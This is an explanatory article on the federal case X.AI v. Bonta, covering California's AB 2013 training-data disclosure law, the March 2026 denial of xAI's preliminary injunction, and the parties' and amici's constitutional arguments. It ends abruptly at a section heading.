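# X.AI v. Bonta: the March 2026 ruling on California's AI training data transparency law

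## The law, the lawsuit and the legal tests

In the federal lawsuit *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence (AI) company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case goes on. He found only that xAI had not yet shown it would probably win, and did not hold that the law is constitutional.

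Judge Bernal's written order is dated Wednesday, March 4, but Reuters's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026) places the decision on Thursday, March 5, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) also refers to a Thursday order. Wednesday is correct, because MLex published *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) at 23:28 GMT on March 4, which was mid-afternoon in California. xAI has since appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard argument on November 18, 2026.

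### Training data

A generative AI system learns from examples to produce text, images, audio or video on request. Its developer gathers a very large amount of material, such as web pages, books, photographs, recordings and computer code, and runs it through a model, which gradually picks up the patterns in it. This material is the training data, and a dataset is one collection of it.

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how developers build an AI model. A developer can buy ready-made datasets, license them, pull data out of other companies' software or compile its own. Engineers then clean the data, for instance by deleting phone numbers that are duplicates or lack an area code, and convert it into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, characters or phrases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in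 a sequence. This takes thousands of graphics processors, weeks of computing and millions of dollars. The result is a foundation model, whose answers can be chaotic. To make the answers more reliable, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, better datasets that people have labeled or selected for a particular purpose.

Developers use different training data, and xAI argues that these choices account for a large part of what sets one company's model apart from another's. For example, companies that want a model that is good at law can all download opinions from the courts' own websites. Some will also think of using Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office, and one might assemble a private collection of briefs on common legal questions.

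Neither side disputes that the training data matters. When the bill came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2024, the committee's *AB 2013* (2024) opened with the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and argued that an AI system's usefulness and fairness depend entirely on its training data. xAI's lawyers similarly wrote that a model is only as good as its training, and the training only as good as the data. The legislature saw this as a reason to tell customers about the data, while xAI sees it as a reason to keep that information from rivals.

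### What AB 2013 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), barely three pages in print, added two sections to the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 contains the definitions, and section 3111 sets out the duty to publish.

The duty falls on developers, defined broadly as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public to use. There is no threshold of size, revenue or computing power, so on its face the law applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Google. It does not cover a tool that a company makes only for its own corporate affiliates, because affiliates do not count as members of the public. Neither do a hospital's medical staff. Developers outside California are covered if Californians can use their system, whether or not they pay for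 it.

The law also required developers to post documentation by January 1, 2026 for systems released since January 1, 2022, almost three years before the governor signed the bill. This covers everything xAI has released, because the company began developing models in 2023. It released Grok-1 that November, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025.

A developer must post documentation again before it releases a "substantial modification", which is any new version or update that materially changes how the system works or how well it performs. Retraining and fine-tuning can both qualify. Because AI companies update their products frequently, this is effectively an ongoing obligation. The statute defines "training" to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, so the law also covers data that a developer uses only to check a finished model.

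The documentation must contain what the statute calls a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least these twelve topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. How many data points they contain. General ranges are enough, and estimates will do for datasets that keep changing.
4. What types of data points they contain: the kinds of labels if the data has labels, and its general characteristics if it has none.
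5. Whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are wholly in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information, as California's consumer privacy law defines it.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed them, and for what purpose.
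10. The period of collection, with a notice if collection is still going on.
11. When the developer first used them in building the system.
12. Whether the developer has used synthetic data, meaning artificial data that a process generates from real "seed" data and that shares some of its statistical features. The developer may add why it needed such data, but does not have to.

Half of these topics begin with the word "whether", and one of several disputes over the wording is how much more than a yes or no they require. Developers do not have to disclose the data itself. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, notes that they may also withhold their source code and model weights, the learned numbers that define a model. However, the statute has no exception for trade secrets and no procedure for marking an item as confidential.

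The law exempts three kinds of system from its documentation requirement. The first is a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as one that only detects intrusions or fraud. The second is a system whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace. The third is a system developed for national security, military or defense purposes and offered only to a federal entity. These exemptions are narrow, so a general chatbot that can also detect fraud does not qualify, and neither does a military model that its developer also sells to the public.

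AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, names no agency to enforce it and gives nobody an express right to sue. The law firm Perkins Coie has noted that a legislative committee expected enforcement to run through California's Unfair Competition Law, and another firm, ECJ, points to the same statute. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful business practice, so a breach of another law can be the basis of a claim under it. The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the practice has cost them money or property, which would be hard to show for a missing web page. It is unclear how many violations one missing summary amounts to, so the potential penalty is uncertain. The state declined to rule out enforcing AB 2013 against xAI, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California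 AI training data law* (2026).

The duty has not changed in substance since 2024. The legislature re-enacted section 3111 in July 2025 as part of AB 1170, which made only nonsubstantive changes, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1170* (2025). AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the re-enacted section, which has the same topics and exemptions. AB 2713, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, amends a separate law, the California AI Transparency Act, rather than AB 2013. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), deals with how large online platforms handle provenance data, the embedded record of where an image or recording came from.

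### From signature to hearing

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28, 2024, giving developers fifteen months to prepare. On December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his official capacity. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's charge that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The complaint asks for a declaration that the law violates the US Constitution and a permanent injunction against its enforcement, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

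On December 30, 2025, the day after it sued, xAI posted a limited disclosure. It described the disclosure as a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and argued that California might well find it inadequate. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. On January 16, xAI moved for a preliminary injunction, which led to the March ruling. California filed its opposition on February 2, and xAI replied on February 9. Judge Bernal heard oral argument on February 23, then asked the state for a further filing. The state submitted it on February 27, xAI responded on March 2, and the judge issued his order on March 4.

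xAI makes three claims:

- Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, government may take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, and xAI argues that forcing it to publish trade secrets (information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner works to keep secret) takes its property for nothing.
- The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak, and xAI argues that AB 2013 makes it tell the public things that it would rather not.
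- The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands, and xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague for a developer to know how much to publish.

In its motion, xAI presents the takings and speech claims "as applied", so it challenges the law as it affects xAI and does not have to prove that the law would be invalid for every developer. It presents the vagueness claim both as applied and on the law's face.

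### What a preliminary injunction requires

A preliminary injunction is a court order, issued early in a case, that blocks some conduct until the court reaches a final decision. Lawsuits over statutes can take years, and the statute normally stays in force in the meantime. Here, an injunction would have barred Bonta and his office from enforcing AB 2013 during the lawsuit.

xAI set out the four things that it had to show:

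1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, which means that it will probably win the case in the end.
2. Without the order it faces irreparable injury, the kind of harm that a later victory cannot undo.
3. That injury outweighs the harm that the order would do to the state.
4. The order would be in the public interest.

Trade secrets show why such orders exist. If xAI published its data sources in January and won its case two years later, its competitors would still know what those sources were. But an injunction also suspends a law that elected legislators passed, and the court must decide on a thin record, before either side has had much chance to gather evidence or question the other's witnesses.

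In constitutional cases, whether a court grants an injunction depends almost entirely on the plaintiff's likelihood of success. Courts generally treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable harm in itself, and xAI relied on precedents to that effect. A plaintiff that can show a probable violation is therefore usually close to getting an injunction, while one that can't will usually lose the motion, however serious its other harms. Judge Bernal found that xAI had a respectable argument but had not shown that it was likely to succeed.

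### Three tests for compelled speech

Whether the speech claim is likely to succeed depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. AB 2013 compels speech, because it requires someone to say something, and it is content-based, because it dictates what the speech must be about. American courts have three main tests for such laws, and the state's chances differ enormously among them.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass, and few laws survive it. It is the normal test for a content-based law, and it can apply even when the compelled statement is purely factual. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, meaning that no less burdensome rule would serve it. One of xAI's main precedents is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional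 fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past collections had actually gone to charity. The Court observed that the state could have published those figures itself without forcing fundraisers to speak.

Commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction, gets less protection. Courts usually apply the Central Hudson test, a form of intermediate scrutiny named after a 1980 case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. If the speech is lawful and not misleading, the state must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but its ban failed the test because it also banned advertising for appliances that would have saved energy. Later decisions have softened "necessary" to mean a reasonable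 fit, so the state must still justify the rule it chose but does not have to choose the least restrictive one.

The Zauderer test is the most lenient. It comes from a 1985 case in which Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that a business has little at stake in withholding plain facts about its own services. Under this test, a state may require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. PPC Land wrongly calls Zauderer the stricter of the two commercial speech tests. How far the test applies outside misleading advertising is unsettled, and the judge treats this as an open question in the parts of the order excerpted in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law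 Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

A food-label example shows how much the choice matters. Supporters of AB 2013 often compared it to food labeling. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told state senators that people know more about the contents of a pack of gum than about AI models, according to the coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*. Suppose that a state orders every maker of bottled sauce to print its ingredients on the label, and one maker with a secret recipe sues.

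Under strict scrutiny, the sauce maker is more likely to win. Protecting people with allergies is surely a compelling interest, but a warning about nuts, milk and shellfish would serve it, and the state would struggle to explain why the label must also mention tamarind. Under Central Hudson, the result is less certain and depends more on evidence. The state can argue that some shoppers avoid certain foods for health or religious reasons, and that a list without quantities keeps most of the recipe secret. The maker can answer that hardly anyone reads the label, or that a shorter list would be enough. Under Zauderer, the maker almost certainly loses, because the ingredients are factual and not seriously disputed, and printing them costs very little.

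The same disclosure requirement can pass or fail depending on which of the three tests a court applies, so the parties argued at length over which one governs AB 2013 before turning to whether the law passes it. xAI argued for strict scrutiny and added that the law would fail any heightened test. California argued that the summaries are commercial speech and that the Central Hudson test applies, and Judge Bernal agreed with the state on that point.

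## xAI's position: the summaries would help only its rivals

xAI's legal arguments rest on a factual claim about who would use a training data summary. According to the company, competitors would study it closely and copy what they could, while ordinary users would get nothing from it. xAI supported this account with declarations (written statements that a witness signs under penalty of perjury) from two employees, Stanley and Barrett. Stanley's covers how the company builds its models and what rivals could learn from its data, and Barrett's mostly covers how the company keeps that information secret.

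### What a rival could learn

xAI maintains that models differ largely because their training data differs. If so, a company that wants an advantage has to find material that its rivals have overlooked or cannot get. xAI says in its motion that developers spend heavily on this search. But a good source can be easy to copy once someone else has found it. For example, if a public summary mentioned a private collection of legal briefs, a rival could start building its own right away.

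xAI is making the usual argument for protecting trade secrets, that companies are unlikely to pay for research if competitors can take the results for free. It notes that the same protection has covered fertilizers, airplane parts and drinks, and sees no reason to treat AI differently, especially given the consulting firm McKinsey's 2024 estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy.

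xAI says that rivals could use four kinds of information about its datasets:

- **Sources.** Competitors would immediately try to acquire whatever they were missing.
- **Size.** The amount of data affects what a model can do, so a rival could compare xAI's figures with its own and work out where its collection is thin.
- **Mix.** xAI has to balance public with non-public material, and text with images and audio. Even if every ingredient is public, outsiders do not know the recipe.
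- **Cleaning.** The way engineers clean and refine the data shows which data they think improves the model most.

xAI named the first three again in its February 2026 reply to the state, according to MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026).

To show that its data is valuable, xAI points out that its models have consistently topped performance benchmarks even though it started later than many competitors. But high scores could owe as much to computing power or engineering skill as to data, so the court decisions that xAI cites are better support. In July 2025, a federal court in California wrote in a case against Stability AI, which makes image generators, that forcing a developer to disclose training data "raises serious competitive concerns". The same court had issued an order in 2024 to protect training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. However,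 those cases concerned the data itself, whereas AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary.

xAI addressed this difference in its September 2026 reply brief to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that competitors could learn which data to pursue even from an incomplete list of its sources, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* That seems right for an unusual source and wrong for an ordinary one. A developer that disclosed a private archive of legal briefs would give something away in a single line, while one that disclosed public web pages would tell competitors nothing new.

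### Why xAI says consumers gain nothing

xAI argues that a list of datasets will not tell people choosing a chatbot how well it works, because it takes technical knowledge to judge whether a collection of data is comprehensive, or whether the sources or size of its datasets make one model better than another. AB 2013 also does not require developers to warn the public about any danger in using their products. The law covers models that few people still use, which xAI considers odd for a law meant to inform consumers.

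xAI says that better information already exists. It publishes model cards, which are documents that report how a model did on various tests. The card for Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, covers whether the model shows political bias and how it responds when someone asks it to give a wrong answer. These tests imitate what customers do with a chatbot, so they measure the model's outputs, while an AB 2013 summary describes its inputs. Outside certifiers can test models too. In xAI's view, reports like these are far more useful to consumers than raw data.

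The argument is strongest for qualities that a test can measure. The legislature wanted the summaries partly to help people identify bias, and a direct test of a model's political bias would probably reveal more than a list of websites. But some of the twelve topics have little to do with performance. A benchmark score does not show whether the developer trained on copyrighted books or personal information, and a customer could care about both even if they were happy with the model's answers. The developer also decides which tests to include on its model card.

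xAI offered little evidence about what consumers actually want. To show that they cannot assess datasets, it cited a single paragraph of Stanley's declaration, and its motion cites no survey of users.

Three weeks after losing the motion, xAI filed an amicus brief in another case, as a non-party that wanted to inform the court. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to hear drug makers' challenge to an Oregon law that requires them to explain their prices. xAI conceded that consumers and the government might well be curious about how developers train AI models and which data they use. But it called its training process the "secret sauce" behind its models, and argued that people's wish to know something does not justify forcing a company to reveal it. Consumers would also like to know, it said, how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag,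 or how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. If curiosity were enough, xAI wrote, states could demand almost any information about a company's products.

The two positions are compatible, because people can be curious about information they cannot use. But the second is easier to defend, since xAI no longer has to show that consumers are uninterested.

xAI made a similar argument in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, where it called Judge Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). It said that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had asserted in the trial court, and that the judge had acknowledged this was not enough. According to xAI, he then denied the injunction on speculation that the state might someday find a better reason (MLex, *California training data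 disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026).

### The exemptions and the reach back to 2022

xAI also finds support in the law's three exemptions for certain security, aviation and defense systems. If a high-level summary revealed nothing important, the state would have little reason to excuse the developer of an intrusion detector from writing one. xAI therefore reads the exemptions as an admission that the summaries expose valuable, confidential information. It also calls them a form of viewpoint discrimination, because California protects that information in some fields and not in others.

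The exemptions suggest that a summary can contain sensitive information. But the legislature may have been thinking of hackers, who could look for kinds of attack missing from the detector's training data. Information can be useful to a hacker but worthless to a competitor, so the exemptions do not show that xAI's summaries would have commercial value.

xAI's other objection to the law's design is that California changed the rules after the company had already spent its money. It released Grok-1 two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Federal and California law both protected trade secrets at the time, and xAI says that it had no reason to expect a state to make it publish them. A developer that knows about a disclosure rule in advance can take it into account when deciding how much to spend on unusual data. One that finds out afterward cannot get the money back.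 Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that the law's retroactive reach could strengthen the company's property claim.

xAI objects that the law covers work it did before it knew about the duty to publish. The 2022 date makes no difference to the company, which did not exist until 2023. The objection applies more to its earlier models. Grok-1 came out before the bill existed, and Grok-2 came out the month before the governor signed it. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when the deadline was already public, but it could still object if it trained them partly on data it had collected earlier.

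### How the three constitutional claims follow

All three of xAI's constitutional claims draw on this account of the industry. xAI argues that information about its datasets is valuable only while it is secret, so by forcing the company to publish it, California destroys that value and takes xAI's property without paying. It also argues that consumers gain nothing from the disclosures, so the state has no good reason to compel them and the law should fail any heightened test for compelled speech.

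The vagueness claim is about how much to publish. xAI could reveal a secret with any extra detail it publishes, but could face an enforcement action if it leaves something out. A developer that cannot tell how much is enough may therefore publish more than the law requires. xAI adds that some developers might stop using datasets they fear California would consider biased.

These claims are in some tension. To show a taking, xAI has to show that AB 2013 requires it to reveal secrets, yet it also argues that nobody can tell what the law requires. It therefore hedges, writing that the law appears to demand the sources, sizes and types of its data, and that several other topics would expose secrets only if a yes or no is not enough. The claim about secrets is weaker if the law requires less detail.

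### What xAI asked for

The injunction xAI requested could also have benefited other developers, because it was not limited to enforcement against xAI. The motion's cover page describes the case as an action for statewide relief.

Besides the constitutional violations, xAI alleged two harms that winning the case later would not repair. It would lose its secrets, and therefore its competitive position in what it calls a trillion-dollar industry. It might also have to spend substantial time and money finding, cataloging and summarizing information about its datasets. These costs rise with the age of the model, and xAI said it could not recover them from the state. Its motion put no figure on either harm. xAI also argued that an injunction would not harm California, because a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law.

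### Outside support on appeal

xAI warned in its motion that AB 2013 "threatens to gut the AI industry". Yet no AI company, and no other outside party, has come to light as a supporter of xAI in the Ninth Circuit. The five organizations that CAIDP listed as planning amicus briefs, itself among them, were all on California's side. One was the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed its brief on July 22, 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed on the same day with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

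In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's separate lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected to that law's exception for algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination. AB 2013 has no similar provision, and the department is not known to have filed anything in the California appeal.

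Other developers' absence from the lawsuit is only weak evidence against xAI's account, because they may have been happy to let xAI bear the cost and publicity of suing. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not sue, had already posted fairly general summaries by January 2026, as Sokhansanj notes. He argues that if the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI would probably have to show that its own would reveal more than theirs do.

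### The two factual claims

xAI's case therefore depends on two factual claims: that the details AB 2013 requires are secret and valuable, and that they are useless to consumers. It is hard for both to be true of the same summary. One that is too vague to help any customer will probably not help a competitor either, and one that is detailed enough to guide a competitor's search for data might also be useful to a business customer with its own engineers. xAI's answer is that its rivals, unlike consumers, have both the expertise to interpret the information and a reason to act on it.

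## California's position: the summaries are product information

California argues that a training data summary is ordinary product information. In its brief to the Ninth Circuit on July 15, 2026, Attorney General Bonta's office wrote that AB 2013 requires "important factual information that will help consumers decide" which AI model to use. It called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state made a similar argument to Judge Bernal in February. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes it as saying that the law covers only "factual and commercial information" and gives developers enough guidance. The state also denied that the law makes anyone disclose a trade secret.

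### What customers cannot find out for themselves

Someone choosing between two chatbots can compare their answers to the same questions, but those answers will not show whether a developer licensed its training data or used people's personal information. The state's case is strongest for facts like these, which often only the developer knows.

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, said consumers could use the summaries to decide whether they trust a system, compare it with its competitors, or make up for its shortcomings. For example, an accountant who learns that a model's data ends in 2024 would know to check what it says about this year's tax rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which printed Irwin's statement, was thinking of both people who buy AI products for their businesses and people who hand over sensitive personal information in return for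 a service. The second group helps explain why the law also covers free products.

### How the legislature narrowed the bill

The state also argues that AB 2013 requires little of developers, who can keep their datasets, code and training details private. The bill's history supports this, because the version that reached the Assembly committee in April 2024 was considerably stricter than the one the Legislature passed.

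| | Bill in April 2024 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI |
| Form | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| Number of data points | A figure, with estimates for changing datasets | General ranges are enough |
| Contents | A definition of each category of data, with formats and sample values | The types of data points |
| Cleaning | A description of it, with its purpose | Whether the developer did any, and its purpose |
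| Dates of use | First and last | First |
| Exemptions | One | Three |

The Assembly committee proposed the words "high-level summary" because it worried that individually harmless facts about each dataset might together let competitors infer exactly which data a developer had used. Legislators made other cuts later. The bill still required sample values in June 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024).

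This makes it harder to argue that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose their recipes. The Institute for Law & AI notes that general information is also harder to claim as a trade secret than specifics such as manufacturing instructions, because it reveals less.

But the legislative history also helps xAI a little, because legislators evidently accepted that enough detail about training data could expose a secret. Both committees used xAI's phrase "secret sauce", the Assembly's to describe training and the Senate's to describe the data. San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate* reports that Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that a developer's selection of datasets "is itself proprietary". If she was right, a summary could reveal too much just by naming the datasets.

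California replies that xAI has not named a secret it would have to publish. The private collection of legal briefs in xAI's motion was only an example, and Judge Bernal wrote of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law reported. xAI could have asked to identify a secret under seal, as courts routinely let parties do with confidential evidence.

### What the legislature hoped to achieve

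Legislators also had aims beyond helping people choose a chatbot. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that transparency about training data helps identify and reduce bias, deal with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and expose privacy and copyright problems. The Assembly committee also raised the presence of child sexual abuse images in training data. AB 2013 serves some of these aims much better than others.

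The law addresses copyright and privacy directly. Developers must say whether their data includes protected works and whether they bought or licensed it. Both committees cited a *New York Times* investigation, which found that Meta had discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to obtain long texts, and that Google had transcribed YouTube videos, potentially violating their creators' copyrights. Two other required disclosures cover personal information and aggregate consumer information. The Assembly committee thought that developers could not remove a person's data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch, which is a good reason to ask about the data beforehand.

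The law addresses hallucinations and bias less directly, since none of the twelve topics mentions either. One topic, synthetic data, is relevant to errors because a model trained on AI output can pick up and amplify earlier models' mistakes. The Assembly committee quoted an article about a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. The tenth model produced gibberish about jackrabbits when asked about historical English architecture. A summary's main clue to bias would be where the data came from.

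AB 2013 does least about child sexual abuse images. Stanford researchers had found 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, a common set of training images gathered from the web. The law does not require developers to say whether their data contains illegal material. A parent would learn about the problem only if the developer named LAION-5B and the parent had heard of the research. Outsiders cannot search a dataset for such images without access to it, which AB 2013 does not give them.

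### Why the state emphasizes consumers

In court, California argues that the law serves consumers' need for accurate information when they decide what to buy, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. This is sensible because the more useful the summaries are to customers, the easier it is to argue that they are commercial speech and that the court should apply a lenient test to the law. Helping novelists find out whether a developer used their books may also be a good reason for a law, but those novelists are not necessarily customers.

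The issue of bias is riskier for California, because xAI suggests that the law pressures developers to avoid datasets the state considers biased, which looks more like regulating opinions than regulating a product. In the passages of the order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Bernal attributes the wording about biases to the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not to legislators or the statute. The federation had written of training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". But the Senate committee's own analysis listed reducing bias among the benefits of transparency, so the state can distance itself more easily from the federation's wording than from the goal of reducing bias.

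Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that leads the largest known group of the state's supporters, has a better answer, which is that bias in this context is a technical fault. A model that predicts traffic from weekday commutes will be wrong about weekends, and one that learns to read medical scans only from older patients may miss life-threatening symptoms in younger ones. A customer would want to know about defects like these. However, people also use "bias" to mean a chatbot's political slant, and neither committee said which kind it meant.

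California's interest in informing consumers is easier to dismiss as trivial than the prevention of child abuse would be, and xAI calls it "curiosity". LASST therefore adds public health, child safety and privacy, and argues that any one of the state's interests would be enough. But the Supreme Court held in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) that a court applying the Central Hudson test must judge a law by the interests the state itself puts forward. If the judges apply that test, LASST may not be able to supply an interest that California has not claimed.

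### The state's supporters

Eighteen other organizations and ten individuals joined LASST's brief. They include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Transparency Coalition, whose co-founder made the comparison with a pack of gum, also signed it.

LASST calls the summaries the equivalent of an ingredient label and names the people it expects to read them. Parents may want to know whether a chatbot on their child's phone learned from data known to contain abuse images, and artists may want to know whether the developer paid for their work. Financial advisers have duties to their clients and could have trouble complying with securities law if they do not know whether a model was trained on inside information. Procurement officers in regulated industries worry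 about copyright and privacy claims. Employers have similar concerns. LASST's lawyers wrote in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* that AI hiring tools are already the subject of lawsuits, and that a company using one cannot judge its legal risk without some transparency.

The case is stronger for professional readers, because they have money at stake and the expertise to interpret an answer. LASST offers some evidence that such customers care. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all promised to protect certain customers against intellectual property claims, which they would have little reason to do if nobody had asked. But a customer with that protection needs a summary less, and the twelve topics do not include inside information.

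LASST points out that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when arguing about trade secrets, and says that the company "cannot have it both ways". The two positions are partly compatible, since a secret recipe also consists of ingredients. LASST also disputes the claim that the law would be economically devastating, saying that xAI has posted a disclosure and has not closed. But that disclosure was deliberately limited, so xAI's survival is little evidence of what a fuller summary would cost.

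The Knight First Amendment Institute defends free speech, but it supports this law even though the law compels speech. It argues that the First Amendment also serves the people who receive information. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute says governments should therefore have "substantial leeway" to pass laws that help accurate and useful product information circulate. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the institute, said that a company that builds an AI system should not also control what people can learn about it.

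The Knight Institute asks for less than the state does. It wants the Ninth Circuit to uphold the denial of the injunction on the speech claim, and its announcement doesn't address xAI's trade secret and vagueness claims. But it takes a broader view of the law's purpose, because it wants people to make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens", in the words of its case page. A citizen may want the information in order to vote or campaign, which is further from a commercial transaction than anything in the state's account.

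The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) joined a number of AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in urging the appeals court to uphold the law. They argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They say undisclosed data can hide problems such as benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions during training and its scores make it look better than it is.

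This is a useful reply to xAI's claim that model cards tell consumers more than summaries do, because a reader who knows nothing about the training data has to take the scores on trust. An AB 2013 summary might reveal contamination if the developer named the test as a source, but it probably wouldn't if the developer referred only to public web pages.

While preparing its brief, CAIDP also argued that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this. AB 2013 could help a little, since it requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their data and why.

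CAIDP expects the summaries to be read mainly by researchers, regulators and reporters, so its argument seems less like the state's than LASST's does. CAIDP's argument is still compatible with the state's. Few shoppers can interpret a laboratory report on a car seat, but many read reviews by people who can. If experts use the summaries to advise the public, xAI's point that ordinary users cannot evaluate a dataset is much weaker.

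CAIDP also listed the Center for Investigative Reporting and a New York University law clinic, acting for intellectual property scholars, as planning briefs in support of the state. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, announced on July 24 that it had joined a brief, though the institute is not among LASST's signatories. It links transparency to competition as well as accountability. The link to competition is slightly awkward for California because xAI's complaint is that the law would help its competitors.

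### A real choice and a limit

California's argument depends on showing that the summaries can affect what people choose. In 2024 Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that without rules on format, developers might publish documents that were "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". The law as passed has no such rules. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that disclosure would help much, since knowing what a model learned from does not tell a customer how well it will do a particular job. That is true, but a customer may have other reasons to prefer one model, such as privacy. The more serious problem is that customers cannot use the summaries to compare models if every developer covers the twelve topics in the same general terms.

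California also needs to explain where the duty to disclose stops. In its March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach to commercial speech has "no limiting principle". The state can answer that AB 2013 concerns what a product is made from. A buyer learns nothing about the leather in a Birkin bag from how Hermès selects its customers, whereas training data shapes every answer a chatbot gives. This distinction is reasonable, though a future legislature could extend the duty further, for instance to what developers pay the people who label their data.

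The term "high-level" is a second limit, but not a very firm one. The twelve topics are a minimum, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained in 2024 that the phrase "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what else the state might expect. Bonta's office could resolve much of this uncertainty by saying how much detail is enough, but it had issued no guidance when the Institute for Law & AI examined the law.

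## The judge's position: xAI has not yet shown it is likely to win

Judge Bernal agreed with xAI that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret, and with California that at least some consumers could use a summary. He denied the motion mainly because xAI had given him too little evidence about its own data and situation, so a company with the same legal arguments and better facts might have won.

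He took up four issues in turn, according to PPC Land:

1. On standing, he found that xAI could bring the case, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement.
2. On takings, he found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough to show that it would probably win.
3. On the First Amendment, he found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, and that xAI might win under the Central Hudson test but had not shown that it was likely to.
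4. On vagueness, he found that the list of twelve topics probably makes the law clear enough, and that xAI's other objections needed more evidence.

xAI won only the first of these.

### Why xAI could sue before California did

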